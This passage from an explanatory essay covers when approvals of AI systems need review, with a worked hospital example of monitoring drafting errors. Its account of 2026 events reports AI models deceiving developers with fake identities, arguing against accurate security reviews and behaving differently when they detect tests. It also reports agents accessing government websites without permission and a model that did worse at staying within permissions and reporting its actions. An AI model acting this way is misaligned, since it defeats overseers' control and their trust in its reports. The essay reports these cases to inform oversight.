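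A system must first pass a full authorisation, and the agency must have a working monitoring programme. The authorising official then receives regular reports and decides at set intervals whether the risk is still acceptable. Some events bring that decision forward, including new information about threats and any significant change to the system. NIST defines a significant change as one likely to substantively affect the system's security or privacy. A new authorising official must also review the risk and sign for it. If Hartley left the hospital, the next chief executive would have to decide, under a rule like this, whether to accept the 48 faulty letters a year.

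When an approved system changes, staff can assess the change and the official can judge whether it needs a new authorisation. This approach can handle almost any kind of change, but staff who want a change may describe it as minor, and the official may never hear about it.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. Ordinarily, the manufacturer needs a new submission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in December 2022, it can include a predetermined change control plan in its application. The plan lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make, explains how it will test and introduce each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the device and the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

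Suppose a company sells AI software that marks possible tumours on adults' lung scans. Its plan allows retraining for new scanners if the software still finds at least 92 per cent of the tumours in a fixed test set. The company can release a retrained version that finds 93 per cent without a new decision by the FDA, but not one that finds 91 per cent. Using the software on children would be outside both the plan and the intended use, so the company would have to apply again however well the software performed.

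Hartley could borrow this idea and approve version 4.2 in advance, provided that it omits no more than six medication changes in 1,000 drafts. But a new version with the same true omission rate as the old one, 0.6 per cent, would fail that test by chance about 39 per cent of the time. The trust would need a larger test or a looser limit. Advance approval also covers only planned changes, so the trust would still need monitoring to detect the effects of what patients discover about the admission form.

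### The triggers developers use

OpenAI requires a fresh review for deployment changes such as releasing the weights, adding significant features, or enabling fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). A small update also needs review if it brings an unexpectedly large increase in ability. In unclear cases the Safety Advisory Group, not the product team, decides whether the framework applies.

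The framework covers only extreme risks, so an update that makes a chatbot flatter its users, as the GPT-4o update did, would probably fall outside the rule. OpenAI also promises to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected, but it sets no deadline for that review and doesn't require anyone to restrict the model in the meantime.

For models covered by EU law, OpenAI will also update its report on a model if something has materially undermined the case for accepting the risk, such as further training, a new connection to other systems or a serious incident. Every six months, it also checks whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It can decide that a report doesn't if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. The first exception is too generous,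 because attackers can learn to get past a model's filters even when its capabilities haven't changed. That should still lead to an update if it undermines the case for accepting the risk, but only if somebody notices. And a new report doesn't necessarily involve a new decision by the approver.

Under a rule Anthropic refined in May 2026, a significantly more capable new model triggers a separate analysis between Risk Reports. A weaker safeguard on an existing model, such as the biological-weapons filters being off on Anthropic's contractor platforms, would not trigger one.

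An approval can also remain in force after the criteria behind it have been replaced. The framework that OpenAI was rewriting in August mostly dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). When a company replaces its standard, it should check whether the systems it approved under the old one would pass the new one.

### What OpenAI withdrew in September 2026

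On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont called this a delay in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), while Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) that OpenAI would not release the model. Both are partly right, because OpenAI cancelled the version planned for October but will use the same base model for future versions of GPT-6, as Jackson reported in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026).

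Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its permissions and the other of whether it reported its own actions.

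OpenAI therefore stopped a release before it happened, rather than revoking its approval of a model already in use. The case is still useful for judging updates because 6.1, judging by its number, was a small change to an approved model. If OpenAI had relied on its approval of GPT-6 Astra, it would have given users a model that was worse in two ways that matter for safety. Comparing each update with the version it replaces is a simple trigger, and it apparently worked here.

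On the same day, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson quotes the institute's findings that the model created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it had stated were real. New evidence like this is a good reason to reopen an existing approval. OpenAI's framework calls for a review if evidence suggests that safeguards are failing, but Jackson does not report whether one took place.

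In the previous week, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had gone beyond their instructions and accessed government websites without permission. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards," Beaumont reported. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI has met that condition, because the condition doesn't specify which safeguards are needed or how well they must work. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and learns from scores. If OpenAI adopts the proposal, people will have to renew their approval while a model is still in training.

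### Fifteen omissions in 1,000 drafts

Suppose that in May 2027 the hospital's pharmacists compare 1,000 new drafts with the patient records before clinicians edit them. They find 15 that omit a medication change. Hartley's approval assumed a rate of 0.6 per cent, or six in 1,000. If that rate still held, the chance of finding 15 or more would be

P(15 or more) = Σ C(1000, *k*) × 0.006^*k* × 0.994^(1000 − *k*) ≈ 0.0013, where the sum runs from *k* = 15 to 1,000.

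That is about one chance in 740, so Hartley should stop relying on 0.6 per cent.

The result is weaker evidence that the system got worse, because the January figure was also an estimate. The two samples contain 21 omissions. If the true rate had stayed the same, each omission would have been equally likely to fall in either sample, and the chance of 15 or more falling in the May sample would have been about 4 per cent. The system may have deteriorated, or the January sample may have contained unusually few omissions by chance. Hartley needs to act in either case, because the approval relied on a number that is probably wrong.

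At 15 in 1,000, the system would produce about 600 faulty drafts a year instead of 240. If clinicians catch 80 per cent, 120 get through, compared with the 48 that Hartley accepted. Hartley approved the system mainly because clinicians working alone send out about 200 such letters a year. At the old error rate, the system would have done better than that as long as clinicians caught more than one omission in six. At the new error rate, they have to catch more than two in three. The true catch rate could be as low as 60 per cent, which would let 240 faulty letters through, so uncertainty about the catch rate could now reverse the decision, though it hardly mattered in January.

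Hartley must first have the pharmacists recheck the 15 drafts and confirm which version is running. They should look for a common cause, such as a ward that has started recording medicines differently. Meanwhile, Hartley must either suspend the system or add a safeguard, such as a pharmacist's check of every draft, and warn clinicians about the higher omission rate. For medication changes alone, there is only a slight case for stopping, since even 240 faulty letters a year is not much worse than 200. Allergies are a stronger reason to suspend, because whatever caused the extra omissions may also affect allergies, and nobody has measured how often clinicians notice a missing one.

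Hartley also needs a better estimate of the catch rate. If the trust planted omissions in 100 drafts and clinicians caught 80, the true rate would probably be above 72 per cent, high enough for the system to still be better than handwritten letters on the best estimate. Hartley can then sign a new approval with the new figures and reasons, or end the system's use. If Hartley does nothing, the trust will be running a system with at least twice the accepted number of faulty letters, and nobody will have recorded why that is acceptable.

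### False alarms and the cost of repeated review

A trigger of 15 rarely gives a false alarm, but it is slow to detect a real problem. The table shows how three possible triggers would perform if pharmacists checked 1,000 drafts a month.

| Omissions that trigger a review | Chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the rate stays at 0.6 per cent | Chance of noticing in the first month that the rate has doubled |
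|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65 per cent | 76 per cent |
| 12 | 21 per cent | 54 per cent |
| 15 | 2 per cent | 23 per cent |

The trust could do better by also adding up the results over three months. With a trigger of 28 omissions in 3,000 drafts, it would have about a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm each quarter and a 93 per cent chance of detecting a doubled omission rate that lasted the whole quarter. But patients would be exposed to the higher rate for up to three months before anyone noticed. A sensible plan would combine the quarterly total with a high monthly trigger for sudden failures.

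False alarms can also harm patients. If the trust needlessly suspended the system for two weeks, clinicians would write about 1,500 letters by hand. About eight of those letters would omit a medication change, compared with two if the system and the checks were working as Hartley assumed. Frequent false alarms may also lead to approval fatigue.

Monitoring also takes staff time. Checking 1,000 drafts a month at five minutes each would take 83 hours, or about half of one pharmacist's working time. For a developer, frequent reviews can make each one worse. In 2024 Anthropic completed a set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline and reported that the extra time had improved them. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests. That was reasonable, but a longer interval leaves more time for unnoticed changes, so the developer also needs good triggers for reviews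 between the scheduled ones.

An organisation can save much of this effort by reviewing only the reasons for approval that a change affects. A new model needs the full set of tests, because almost every figure in the file came from tests of the old model. After the screen redesign, the hospital could put the allergy list back beside the draft, or run a short trial to see whether clinicians still open the list.
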